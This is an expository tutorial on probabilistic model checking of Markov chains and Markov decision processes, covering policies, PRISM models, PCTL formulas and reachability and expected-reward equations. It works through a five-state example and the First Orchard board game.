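# Probabilistic Model Checking of Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes

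## Markov chains, Markov decision processes and policies

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for computing how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement when its behaviour is partly random. Wireless links lose messages, hardware fails, and some algorithms make random choices by design. An engineer may want to know the probability that a packet arrives within five milliseconds, or how much power a sensor network uses on average in an hour. Both examples come from *Probabilistic Model Checking: Advances and Applications*, an introduction to the field by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker.

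Probabilistic model checking takes two inputs. The first is a model, which lists the states the system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. The second is a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. A program then computes the answer from the whole model, so it accounts for every possible run, including rare ones that a simulation can miss because it samples only some runs. The answer describes the model, so its accuracy for the real system depends on how well the model fits that system.

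### Markov chains

The simplest model is the discrete-time Markov chain. It has a set $S$ of states, one of which is the initial state, and a transition matrix $P$. The entry $P(s,s')$ is the probability that the system moves from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, so each row of $P$ sums to 1. A labelling specifies which basic facts, such as "goal" or "hazard", hold in each state.

The next state depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. A model can still account for relevant history by including it in the state. For example, if a third attempt to send a message has different odds of success from the first, the modeller can add a counter of attempts to the state, though this increases the number of states.

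*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues) uses a five-state example small enough to work through by hand. Its states are I (the initial state), T, B, Goal and Fail. We first consider a version without decisions. From I, the system stays in I with probability 0.9 and moves to T with probability 0.1. From T, it moves to Goal with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. From B, it returns to I. Goal and Fail lead only to themselves, so a run that enters either stays there.

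A path is a sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the path I, I, T, Goal has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

A requirement such as "the system eventually reaches Goal" is about infinite paths, and a single infinite path often has probability zero, as any particular infinite series of coin tosses does. The theory therefore assigns probabilities to sets of paths. The cylinder set of a finite path is the set of all infinite paths that begin with it, and it has the same probability as the finite path. These probabilities uniquely determine the probability of every set built from cylinder sets, including every set of paths that a temporal-logic formula describes.

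In the example, only one infinite path begins with I, I, T, Goal, because the run then stays in Goal for ever. That one path has the whole 0.072. For the probability that the first visit to T leads straight to Goal, one adds up the paths that wait in I for different lengths of time:

$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 0.08 \times 10 = 0.8.$$

A run could also stay in I forever, but the probability of not having left I after $n$ steps is $0.9^n$, which tends to zero. "With probability 1" is therefore a slightly weaker statement than "on every path".

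To model quantities such as time or energy, the modeller attaches numbers to states or transitions and adds them up along a path. The literature calls these numbers rewards, even when they represent costs. If each step that starts outside Goal and Fail has a reward of 1, the path I, I, T, Goal has a total reward of 3. Hartmanns and colleagues allow only non-negative rewards, since a path with both positive and negative rewards may have no well-defined total. For example, the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does not converge.

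### Decisions and policies

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds decisions. Each state offers one or more actions; first comes the choice of an action, and then chance determines the next state. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the model checker Storm, define an MDP by a finite set $S$ of states with an initial state, a finite set $Act$ of actions, a labelling, and a partial function

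$$\mathbf{P} : S \times Act \to \mathrm{Distr}(S),$$

where $\mathrm{Distr}(S)$ is the set of probability distributions over $S$. The function is partial because some actions are unavailable in some states. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one available action per state.

The full five-state example has two actions, t and b, for the top and the bottom route in the original drawing:

| State | Action | Next state |
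|---|---|---|
| I | t | I with 0.9, T with 0.1 |
| I | b | B |
| T | t | Goal with 0.8, B with 0.2 |
| B | t | I |
| B | b | Goal with 0.5, Fail with 0.5 |
| Goal | (one action only) | Goal |
| Fail | (one action only) | Fail |

The top route is likely to succeed but slow, taking ten steps on average just to leave I. The bottom route reaches B immediately, and an action available there either succeeds or fails for good, each with probability 1/2.

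A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Formally, it is a function $\sigma$ from finite paths to probability distributions over the actions available in the path's last state, so its choices can depend on the whole history and can be random. Policies are also called strategies, schedulers or adversaries. A policy is memoryless if its choices depend only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. In the example, only I and B have more than one action, with two each, so there are four memoryless deterministic policies. There are infinitely many policies with memory, such as the one that chooses t the first ten times it visits I and b after that.

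A policy resolves every choice in an MDP, and the result is a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless deterministic policy $\sigma$, this chain has the same states as the MDP, and its transition probabilities are $P^\sigma(s,s') = \mathbf{P}(s,\sigma(s))(s')$. The policy that always chooses t induces the decision-free chain above, so the path I, I, T, Goal has probability 0.072 under that policy. Under a policy that chooses b in I, the same path has probability zero. The probability of a path in an MDP is therefore defined only with respect to a policy.

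If a policy uses memory, the current state no longer determines the next action, so the induced chain must be constructed differently. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the finite paths of the MDP as the chain's states, of which there are infinitely many. If the policy needs only finite memory, a finite chain is enough, with each state pairing an MDP state with a memory state. For example, the chain for the policy that gives up after ten tries has a separate copy of state I for each number of tries so far.

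### Who makes the choices

The definition leaves open who or what picks the actions, and people use MDPs in two quite different ways.

The choices in an MDP can belong to a controller that somebody is designing, and the aim is then to find the best policy. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen give robotics as an example in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. The choices are the robot's movements, and planning means finding a policy under which the robot completes its tasks on a safe route. In the five-state example, a controller that wants to reach Goal should always choose t. Each visit to T succeeds with probability 0.8, and each failure leads back to I for another attempt, so the run reaches Goal with probability 1.

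The choices in a Markov decision process can also stand for events that the designer does not control and to which nobody can assign a probability. One example is the order in which concurrent processes take their steps, which depends on their relative speeds and on the operating system. Another is an attacker's next move, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues also include the parts of a system that the modeller has left unspecified. Any probability assigned to these would be a guess that affected every result. Leaving them as choices avoids the guess, but a claim about the system must then hold for every policy, including the worst one.

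Suppose an opponent picks the actions in the example. If the opponent plays b in both I and B, the system reaches Fail with probability 0.5. No policy, with or without memory, can make this probability higher, because the only step that can lead to Fail is equally likely to lead to Goal. An opponent who prefers delay can instead play b in I and t in B, so that the run alternates between I and B forever and never reaches Goal or Fail.

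Whether the minimum or maximum probability matters depends on who makes the choices. Suppose the probability of Fail must be at most 0.1. If a controller makes the choices, the relevant value is the minimum over all policies, which is 0, so the controller can meet the requirement. If the environment makes the choices in the same model, the relevant value is the maximum, which is 0.5, so the system violates the requirement. A published probability for an MDP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a maximum or a minimum and who makes the choices.

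Many systems involve choices by both a controller and its environment, as when a robot plans its route while people walk around it. Taking a single maximum or minimum over an MDP's policies treats all these choices as if one player made them. Stochastic games assign each state to a player, so they can model the controller and its environment as opponents.

MDPs also assume that policies can use the exact current state. This is too optimistic for a robot with poor sensors, for which the appropriate model is a partially observable MDP, where the policy can use only observations. Volk and colleagues note that verifying such models is undecidable in general. In worst-case analysis, the same assumption includes schedulers that use information no real scheduler could have, so the resulting bound is safe but can be pessimistic.

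### Writing a model in the PRISM language

Nobody writes out the transition table of a realistic system. Modellers write a short program, and a tool generates the states from it. A widely used notation is the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In it the five-state example looks like this:

```
mdp

module routes
  // 0 = I, 1 = T, 2 = B, 3 = Goal, 4 = Fail
  s : [0..4] init 0;

  [t] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1);
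  [b] s=0 -> (s'=2);
  [t] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=2);
  [t] s=2 -> (s'=0);
  [b] s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=4);
  [stay] s>=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal" = s=3;
label "fail" = s=4;

rewards "steps"
  s<3 : 1;
endrewards
```

The variable `s` holds the current state. The states have numbers because `I` is a reserved word in the language. Each line that begins with square brackets is a command. The brackets hold the name of the action, the condition before the arrow is the guard, and the possible updates follow the arrow with their probabilities. In an update, `s'` means the new value of `s`. Two commands have the guard `s=0`, which creates the choice between t and b in state I. The update `true` changes nothing.

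To build the model, the tool starts from the initial state and applies every command whose guard holds there. From state 0 it finds states 1 and 2, and from these it finds states 3 and 4. It stops when it finds no new states.

For five states, the program is hardly shorter than the table, but it saves space when a model has several variables. The PRISM manual gives an example of two processes that share a resource. Their variables, `x` and `y`, each range from 0 to 2, where 2 means "using the resource". Three commands per process describe all of their behaviour. Eight of the nine combinations of values can occur, and the guards rule out the ninth, in which both variables are 2.

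In the same example, the first word of the PRISM file determines how the model treats the choice of which process moves. At the start either process may move, and whichever does advances with probability 0.2. If the file begins with `mdp`, the choice is left to an unspecified scheduler. If it begins with `dtmc`, for discrete-time Markov chain, PRISM picks between the two commands with equal probability, so the system stays where it is with probability 0.8 and each process advances with probability 0.1. Any probability computed from the `dtmc` version holds only for the scheduler that makes this random choice.

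Volk and colleagues work with a larger model, the children's board game First Orchard. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, and a raven approaches along a path. The players cooperate, and they win if they clear the trees before the raven arrives. They throw a die on which four faces each name a fruit to pick, the raven face moves the raven one step, and the basket face lets the players pick any fruit. The players have a choice only when the die shows the basket, and with the best policy they win with probability 0.6314.

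The model has 22,469 states. Each of the four trees holds zero to four pieces of fruit, which gives 5⁴ = 625 arrangements, 624 of them with some fruit left. The raven can be one to five steps away, so there are 624 × 5 = 3,120 positions in which play continues. Each position corresponds to seven states, one before the throw and one for each face of the die, which gives 21,840 states. The remaining 629 states are finished games, 624 in which the raven has arrived and 5 in which the trees are empty. A smaller version with two trees, two pieces on each and the raven starting two steps away has 90 states. The number of states multiplies in this way whenever a modeller adds a component, and this growth is the best-known practical limit of probabilistic model checking.

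### Origins

MDPs were used in operations research before they were used in verification. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) studied a machine that wears out as it produces items. At each stage the owner can carry on, inspect one of several possible sources of failure, or replace parts. The state records how many items the machine has made since the owner last examined each source, and the aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost per item.

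Computer scientists came to the same models in the 1980s while trying to prove randomised algorithms correct, which is difficult when several processes run at once. Sharir, Pnueli and Hart, in *Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, treated a program as a Markov chain and gave a general method for proving its properties. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, modelled concurrent programs as chains with additional states in which a scheduler picks the next step and may use the history to do so. Ten years later Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, determined the computational complexity of checking both kinds of program. They assume the worst case for the scheduler's choices, counting a concurrent program as correct if it satisfies its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler.

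The logic PCTL, from the 1990s, made it possible to state a wider range of requirements, first for Markov chains and then for MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking: Applications and Trends* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a more recent shift towards computing policies for robots and other autonomous systems from a formal specification. This addresses the same kind of question that Bellman asked about his machine, which was what its owner should do next.

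## What PCTL can express and how a formula is checked

PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a common notation for writing requirements on Markov chains and MDPs in a form that a model checker can process. *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (Hansson and Jonsson, 1994) introduced it for requirements with both a deadline and a probability, such as a 98% chance of service within two seconds of a request. PCTL is based on CTL, an older logic for systems without probabilities, in which a formula can require something on all paths or on some path. PCTL replaces "all" and "some" with a bound on the probability. The 1994 paper covered only Markov chains. According to PRISM's documentation, the algorithm for MDPs comes from a 1995 paper by Bianco and de Alfaro.

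### State formulas and path formulas

A state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false on a path:

$$\Phi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid \mathsf{P}_{\bowtie p}[\varphi]$$

$$\varphi ::= \mathsf{X}\,\Phi \mid \Phi\;\mathsf{U}\;\Phi \mid \Phi\;\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\;\Phi$$

Here $\Phi$ is a state formula, $\varphi$ a path formula, $a$ a label such as "goal", $\bowtie$ one of $<, \le, \ge, >$, $p$ a probability and $k$ a number of steps. The three path operators have these meanings:

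- $\mathsf{X}\,\Phi$ ("next") holds if $\Phi$ is true in the second state of the path.
- $\Phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\Phi_2$ ("until") holds if $\Phi_2$ is true in some state of the path and $\Phi_1$ is true in every state before it.
- $\Phi_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\,\Phi_2$ ("step-bounded until") also requires that $\Phi_2$ become true within $k$ steps.

Two common abbreviations are $\mathsf{F}\,\Phi$ ("eventually"), which stands for $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\Phi$, and $\mathsf{G}\,\Phi$ ("always"), which means that $\Phi$ holds in every state along a path. Requiring $\mathsf{G}\,\Phi$ to have probability at least $p$ is the same as requiring $\mathsf{F}\,\neg\Phi$ to have probability at most $1-p$.

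The probability operator $\mathsf{P}_{\bowtie p}[\varphi]$ turns a path formula $\varphi$ into a state formula, which can then appear inside another formula. In a Markov chain, $\mathsf{P}_{\bowtie p}[\varphi]$ is true in a state $s$ if the total probability of the paths from $s$ that satisfy $\varphi$ meets the bound $\bowtie p$. PCTL measures time in steps, and models with continuous time need a related logic, CSL.

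In PRISM's notation, with labels in quotation marks, some typical formulas look like this:

| Formula | In English |
|---|---|
| `P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "goal" ]` | With probability at least 0.99, the system reaches the goal without a collision on the way. |
| `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors>5 ]` | The probability of more than five errors within 100 steps is below 0.1. |
| `P<=0.1 [ !"initialised" U "request" ]` | The probability that a request arrives before the system has finished initialising is at most 0.1. |
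| `P>=1 [ G ("request" => P>=0.98 [ F<=2 "served" ]) ]` | Whenever there is a request, the chance of service within two steps is at least 0.98. |

The error-count formula comes from the PRISM manual and the initialisation formula from *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018). A robot that stands still forever avoids every collision but fails the collision formula, because "until" requires it to reach the goal. Collisions in the goal state or after it do not violate the formula, because the condition covers only the states before the goal. To rule out a collision in the goal state, a modeller has to write `"goal" & !"collision"` on the right-hand side.

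### Expected rewards

The original PCTL cannot express expected values, so tools add a reward operator R. `R<=5 [ F "end" ]` means that the expected reward collected before the first "end" state is at most 5, and `R<=5 [ C<=10 ]` puts the same limit on the expected reward over the first ten steps. Both examples follow Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*.

A path that never reaches the target counts as having infinite reward, so the expectation is infinite whenever the probability of missing the target is positive. In the five-state example, the policy that plays b in both I and B finishes after two steps, but its expected number of steps to Goal is infinite because half of the runs end in Fail. To measure how long a run takes to finish either way, the target must be `"goal" | "fail"`.

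Even when the expected cost is at most 5, a few runs can have a much higher cost. Baier and colleagues therefore include a cost-bounded version of "until", which puts a bound on the probability of reaching the target within a given cost.

### Probability 1 and every path

A single path of probability zero can make a CTL formula false, but it has no effect on a PCTL formula. Under the policy that always chooses t, `P>=1 [ F "goal" ]` is true in I. The CTL formula `A [ F "goal" ]`, which PRISM also accepts, is false there because of the path that stays in I forever.

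An "always" formula holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on every path. As Baier and colleagues explain, a path that violates $\mathsf{G}\,a$ does so after finitely many steps, and the finite path up to that point has positive probability. `P>=1 [ G !"collision" ]` therefore rules out a collision on every path of the model. An "eventually" formula, however, can hold with probability 1 even if some infinite paths never reach the goal, provided those paths have total probability 0.

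### All policies or some policy

In an MDP, $\mathsf{P}_{\bowtie p}[\varphi]$ is true in a state if the bound holds under every policy. We therefore compare an upper bound with the maximum probability over all policies, and a lower bound with the minimum.

In an MDP, negating a formula with P is different from reversing its inequality. Exactly one of `P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ]` and `P>0.1 [ F "fail" ]` is true in a state of a Markov chain, but both are false in state I of the five-state MDP, because one policy reaches Fail with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0. The negation `!(P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ])` means that some policy reaches Fail with a probability above 0.1. Similarly, `!(P<1 [ F "goal" ])` means that some policy reaches Goal with probability 1, which is true in I.

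In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) distinguish two problems that use the same formulas. Verification establishes that a formula holds under all policies, while strategy synthesis looks for one policy under which it holds. In the example, `P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ]` fails verification, but the synthesis problem has a simple solution: always play t. Saying that an MDP "satisfies" a formula is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies which problem they solved.

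Each P in a formula also ranges over policies separately. The conjunction `!(P<1 [ F "goal" ]) & !(P<0.5 [ F "fail" ])` is true in I, although no single policy can reach Goal with probability 1 and Fail with probability at least 0.5. Finding one policy that meets several bounds together requires different algorithms.

### Formulas and queries

Katoen emphasises in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that a PCTL formula is either satisfied or not. Engineers often want the probability itself, so tools let them replace the outermost bound with a question mark. The query `P=? [ F "goal" ]` returns a probability for a Markov chain, but a query on an MDP must use `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`. The winning probability given earlier for First Orchard is the answer to a `Pmax=?` query.

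Computing the probability is usually more informative than checking it against a threshold, since a threshold check gives the same result for a near miss and a complete failure. But nested operators must keep their thresholds, because checking the outer operator requires the set of states in which the inner formula is true, and a query that returns a number does not define such a set.

### Checking from the inside out

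The algorithm computes the set of states that satisfy each subformula. It starts with the innermost subformulas and works outwards, using each finished set as a label in the next step. It handles negation by taking the complement of a set and conjunction by intersecting two sets. Only the P and R operators require probability calculations.

Take the formula

`P>=0.5 [ G !(P<=0 [ F "goal" ]) ]`

on the five-state MDP. It means that, under every policy, the system has at least an even chance of never entering a dead end, that is, a state from which no policy can reach Goal.

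1. The label "goal" holds in {Goal}.
2. `P<=0 [ F "goal" ]` holds where even the best policy has no chance of reaching Goal, which is {Fail}.
3. The negation holds in the complement, {I, T, B, Goal}.
4. The outer operator has a lower bound, so the algorithm needs the minimum probability of staying in {I, T, B, Goal} forever. That is 1 minus the maximum probability of reaching Fail. The maximum is 0.5 from I and from B, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from T, so the minimum is 0.5 from I and B, 0.9 from T, 1 from Goal and 0 from Fail.
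5. Comparing these values with 0.5 leaves {I, T, B, Goal}. The initial state I is in this set, so the MDP satisfies the formula.

For "next", the algorithm adds up the probabilities of each action's successors in the relevant set, then takes the maximum or minimum over the actions. For step-bounded "until", it repeats a similar calculation once per step. For unbounded "until", it first analyzes the model's graph, then solves equations for the states that this analysis leaves unresolved.

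### Finding the zeros and ones without arithmetic

Some states reach the target with probability exactly 0 or exactly 1. A search through the graph finds them, using only which transitions are possible. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give four algorithms, one for each combination of minimum or maximum with 0 or 1. PRISM's names for them end in A for "all policies" or E for "there exists a policy". With Goal as the target they give:

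| Algorithm | Condition | States |
|---|---|---|
| Prob0A | Every policy reaches Goal with probability 0 | Fail |
| Prob1E | Some policy reaches Goal with probability 1 | I, T, B, Goal |
| Prob0E | Some policy reaches Goal with probability 0 | I, B, Fail |
| Prob1A | Every policy reaches Goal with probability 1 | Goal |

Prob0A searches backwards from the target. T and B each have an action that can lead to Goal, and I has an action that can lead to T. The search never reaches Fail, so the probability from Fail is 0 under every policy.

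Prob1E finds its states by elimination, which Baier and colleagues describe as pruning. It first removes every state with no path to the target, which here is only Fail. It then removes every action that might lead to a removed state, which here is b in B. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. In this example, nothing more is removed, because B can still return to I, and I can still reach Goal through T.

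For minimum probabilities, Prob0E collects the states from which every policy has a positive probability of reaching the target. It starts with Goal and adds a state only if each of its actions can lead to a state already in the set. This adds T but not I or B, because action b in I leads only to B, and action t in B leads only to I. A policy can therefore alternate between I and B forever without reaching Goal. Prob1A then starts with Goal and T and removes any state with an action that can lead outside the set. T has an action that can lead to B, so only Goal remains.

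This analysis gives the maximum probability of reaching Goal for all five states. For the minimum, only the probability for T remains to be calculated, and it is 0.8.

The sizes of the probabilities do not matter here because the model is finite. A state has probability 0 if no path leads from it to the target. For probability 1, if the target can still be reached under a memoryless policy from every state the run can visit, then there are a number of steps $n$ and a probability $c > 0$ such that the run reaches the target from any of these states within $n$ steps with probability at least $c$. The probability of missing the target in $m$ successive blocks of $n$ steps is therefore at most $(1-c)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows. Changing the 0.9 in the example to 0.999 would make the expected wait in I a hundred times longer, but the probability of reaching Goal would still be 1.

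A policy can use only actions that survive the pruning and still never reach the target. In the example, b in I and t in B both survive, but a policy that chooses both circles forever. Baier and colleagues warn about this problem. To avoid it, a tool must choose actions that also make progress towards the target.

The graph analysis saves work and protects against rounding errors. Kwiatkowska and Parker check `P>0.8 [ !"a" U "b" ]` on a chain with six states. The graph search determines the probability for four of them, and solving two equations gives 0.8 and 8/9 for the other two. The state with probability exactly 0.8 fails the strict bound. If a numerical method returned 0.8000001 for that state, it would wrongly count as satisfying the formula, and any larger formula containing this one would be checked using the wrong set of states.

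### A limited number of steps

For a step-bounded formula, the algorithm counts up from zero steps. Let $x_s^n$ be the maximum probability of reaching Goal from $s$ within $n$ steps. Then $x_{\text{Goal}}^n = 1$ for every $n$, $x_s^0 = 0$ for all other states, and for those states

$$x_s^{n} = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,a)(s') \cdot x_{s'}^{n-1}.$$

The best result with $n$ steps left thus follows from the best results with $n-1$ steps left. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that this is a finite number of steps of value iteration, a method that unbounded problems can use only as an approximation. The five-state example gives:

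| Steps left | From I | From T | From B | Best action in I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | no difference |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | b |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.5 | t |
| 4 | 0.576 | 0.9 | 0.54 | t |

With two steps left in I, playing t succeeds only if the run moves to T and then straight to Goal, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Playing b leads to B, where a second b succeeds with probability 0.5. With three steps left, there is time to try t once first. The run moves to T with probability 0.1, and from there it reaches Goal within the remaining two steps with probability 0.9. Otherwise it stays in I, where playing b twice succeeds with probability 0.5. The total probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

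So `P<=0.5 [ F<=2 "goal" ]` is true in I and `P<=0.5 [ F<=3 "goal" ]` is false. The best policy for three steps chooses t on the first visit to I and b on the second, so its choice depends on how many steps have passed. No memoryless deterministic policy reaches the goal within three steps with probability greater than 0.5. For an "until" formula without a step bound, some memoryless deterministic policy always achieves the maximum probability, and some memoryless deterministic policy always achieves the minimum.

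### PCTL compared with LTL

Every "next" or "until" in PCTL sits directly inside a P operator. Linear temporal logic, LTL, lets these operators combine freely into a description of a single path, with one probability bound around the whole. Baier and colleagues give an example that PCTL cannot express: whenever someone presses button 1, the system stays operational until someone presses button 2. As an LTL requirement with a threshold this is

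`P>=0.9 [ G ("press1" => ("operational" U "press2")) ]`

The closest PCTL formula puts another P operator, say with the bound 0.9, around the inner "until". This inner bound applies to each press separately. If the system survives each press with probability 0.99, independently of the others, every press meets the inner bound. But the chance of surviving a hundred presses is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the LTL requirement fails.

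LTL, in turn, cannot express Hansson and Jonsson's kind of requirement, in which every request has its own 98% chance of service. Two small Markov chains illustrate this. In the first, every run reaches the same request state, from which the request is served with probability 0.98 and lost otherwise. In the second, a run enters a request state that always leads to service with probability 0.98, and one that never does with probability 0.02. Both chains produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities, so every LTL formula has the same probability in both. The PCTL formula is true in the first chain but false in the second, because requests in one of its states are never served. An operator who promises each customer a 98% chance of service therefore needs the PCTL formula. The logic PCTL* includes both PCTL and LTL.

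PCTL takes less time to check than LTL. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, the time for PCTL is linear in the size of the formula and polynomial in the number of states, for both Markov chains and MDPs. The time also grows with the value of any step bound, so a limit of 1,000,000 steps requires a million rounds of computation even though it takes only seven digits to write. For LTL, the time is still polynomial in the number of states but doubly exponential in the size of the formula, because the algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton. Better algorithms reduce this to a single exponential for Markov chains, but the double exponential is unavoidable for MDPs.

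## Reachability probabilities and expected rewards

To check an unbounded "until" formula $\Phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\Phi_2$, the model checker makes every state that violates both $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ absorbing, then computes the probability of reaching a $\Phi_2$ state. For reward formulas, it computes expected rewards. Both quantities are solutions of equations that relate each state's value to the values of its successors.

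### The equations of a Markov chain

Let $x_s$ be the probability of ever reaching a target state from $s$. If $s$ is itself a target, $x_s = 1$. From any other state the run takes one step, and what follows depends only on where it lands:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, x_{s'}.$$

In the five-state example, take the policy that plays t in I and b in B, with Goal as the target. The induced chain has the equations

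$$x_I = 0.9\,x_I + 0.1\,x_T,\quad x_T = 0.8 + 0.2\,x_B,\quad x_B = 0.5 + 0.5\,x_{Fail},\quad x_{Fail} = x_{Fail}.$$

The last equation holds for any value of $x_{Fail}$. If $x_{Fail} = c$, then $x_B = 0.5 + 0.5c$ and $x_I = x_T = 0.9 + 0.1c$, so there is a solution for every $c$ between 0 and 1. No run leaves Fail, so the right choice is $c = 0$, which gives 0.5 for B and 0.9 for I and T. This solution is the smallest in every state.

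The same holds for every Markov chain. Let $x^n$ be the list of probabilities of reaching the target within $n$ steps. Then $x^0$ is 1 for targets and 0 elsewhere, and inserting $x^n$ into the right-hand sides gives $x^{n+1}$. As $n$ grows, $x^n$ rises towards the reachability probability, because a run that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps. Let $y$ be any non-negative solution. Then $x^0 \le y$. Since the coefficients are non-negative, larger numbers on the right never give smaller ones on the left. Inserting $y$ gives $y$ back, so $x^1 \le y$, $x^2 \le y$, and so on. The limit is therefore also at most $y$.

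The equations for the reachability probabilities of a Markov chain have only one solution if a graph search first finds all the states with probability 0 and their variables are set to zero. Gaussian elimination can then compute this solution.

### The Bellman equations of an MDP

In an MDP, the equations also contain the choice of action. For maximum probabilities they are

$$x_s = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,a)(s')\, x_{s'}$$

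for every non-target state, and for minimum probabilities "min" replaces "max". These are the Bellman equations. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, state the general theorem: in both cases the reachability probabilities are the least solution.

Setting the zeros first makes the solution unique for minimum probabilities, but not always for maximum ones. Consider the maximum probability of reaching Fail. With $x_{Fail} = 1$ and $x_{Goal} = 0$, the remaining equations are

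$$x_I = \max(0.9\,x_I + 0.1\,x_T,\; x_B),\quad x_T = 0.2\,x_B,\quad x_B = \max(x_I,\; 0.5).$$

The equations hold for any $v$ from 0.5 to 1, with $x_I = x_B = v$ and $x_T = 0.2v$. The true solution has $v = 0.5$. The false solutions exist because a run can go back and forth between I and B, so each of the two values can depend on the other. The set {I, B} is an end component, meaning that under some policy a run can stay in it forever and visit all its states. Many tools merge each end component into a single state before they solve the equations.

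### Why memoryless policies are enough

For unbounded reachability, no policy with memory or randomisation does better than the best memoryless deterministic one. Memory does not help because, with no deadline, the best achievable chance of reaching the target depends only on the current state. Randomising does not help either, because an average of the actions' values cannot exceed the highest of them.

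An optimal policy can be obtained from the maximum probabilities by picking an action in each state that attains the maximum. When actions tie, the policy must choose one that makes progress towards the target, as with the actions that survive the pruning, or the run may cycle forever without reaching it. The target then remains reachable from every state with a positive value, so the induced chain's equations have a single solution once the states with value zero are set to zero. The maximum probabilities satisfy those equations, so they are the probabilities that this policy achieves. When minimising, any of the tied actions works, because a run that cycles forever only lowers the probability.

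There are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so a best one exists, but trying them all is hopeless. First Orchard has more than $10^{1500}$.

### Expected rewards and runs that miss the target

For expected rewards, the value is 0 in target states, and elsewhere

$$e_s = \mathrm{rew}(s) + \min_{a} \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,a)(s')\, e_{s'},$$

or the same with "max". Memoryless deterministic policies suffice here too. To count steps to Goal, let every state except Goal and Fail have reward 1. Under the policy that always plays t,

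$$e_I = 1 + 0.9\,e_I + 0.1\,e_T,\quad e_T = 1 + 0.2\,e_B,\quad e_B = 1 + e_I.$$

The first equation simplifies to $e_I = 10 + e_T$, and the other two give $e_T = 1.2 + 0.2\,e_I$. Solving these gives $e_I = 14$, $e_T = 4$ and $e_B = 15$.

Other policies can end in Fail, and their expected number of steps depends on a convention. Under the one introduced with PCTL, a run that misses the target has infinite reward. Under the alternative, it counts with whatever it collects in total. The four memoryless deterministic policies compare as follows:

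| Choice in I | Choice in B | Probability of Goal | Steps, if missing Goal costs ∞ | Steps, if a miss costs what the run collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| t | b | 0.9 | ∞ | 11.2 |
| b | b | 0.5 | ∞ | 2 |
| b | t | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

The minimum is 14 under the first convention and 2 under the second, and different policies attain it. Under the second convention, an optimiser picks the policy that fails half the time, because a run accumulates no further cost once it is in Fail. That result is useful for estimating how much energy a mission will use however it ends, but it is a poor basis for designing a controller that should succeed. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the infinite-cost convention is standard in the literature and in tool competitions.

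The second convention corresponds to the least solution of the equations, while the first corresponds to neither the least nor the greatest. Assigning infinity to every non-target state solves the equations in this example, even though the true value from I under the first convention is 14. A tool therefore uses graph search to find the states whose value is infinite, then solves the equations for the remaining states.

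Free loops can still give the equations more than one solution when the aim is to minimise expected cost. Suppose each step from T costs 1 and all other steps are free. Always playing t leads to an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 visits to T, so the minimum expected cost from I is 1.25. But the equations also hold when I and B share any value between 0 and 1.25, since moving back and forth between them is free. The largest finite solution is the correct one here.

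### First Orchard by hand

The 90-state version of First Orchard is small enough to solve by hand. Its die has four equally likely faces: apple, cherry, basket and raven.

Suppose one apple is left and the raven is one step away. The apple and basket faces win the game, the raven face loses it, and the cherry face changes nothing. The winning probability $w$ therefore satisfies $w = 1/4 + 1/4 + w/4$, so $w = 2/3$. The other positions follow one at a time:

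| Fruit left on the two trees | Raven one step away | Raven two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 19/24 |
| 2 and 0 | 4/9 | 20/27 |
| 2 and 1 | 13/36 | 145/216 |
| 2 and 2 | 13/48 | 329/576 |

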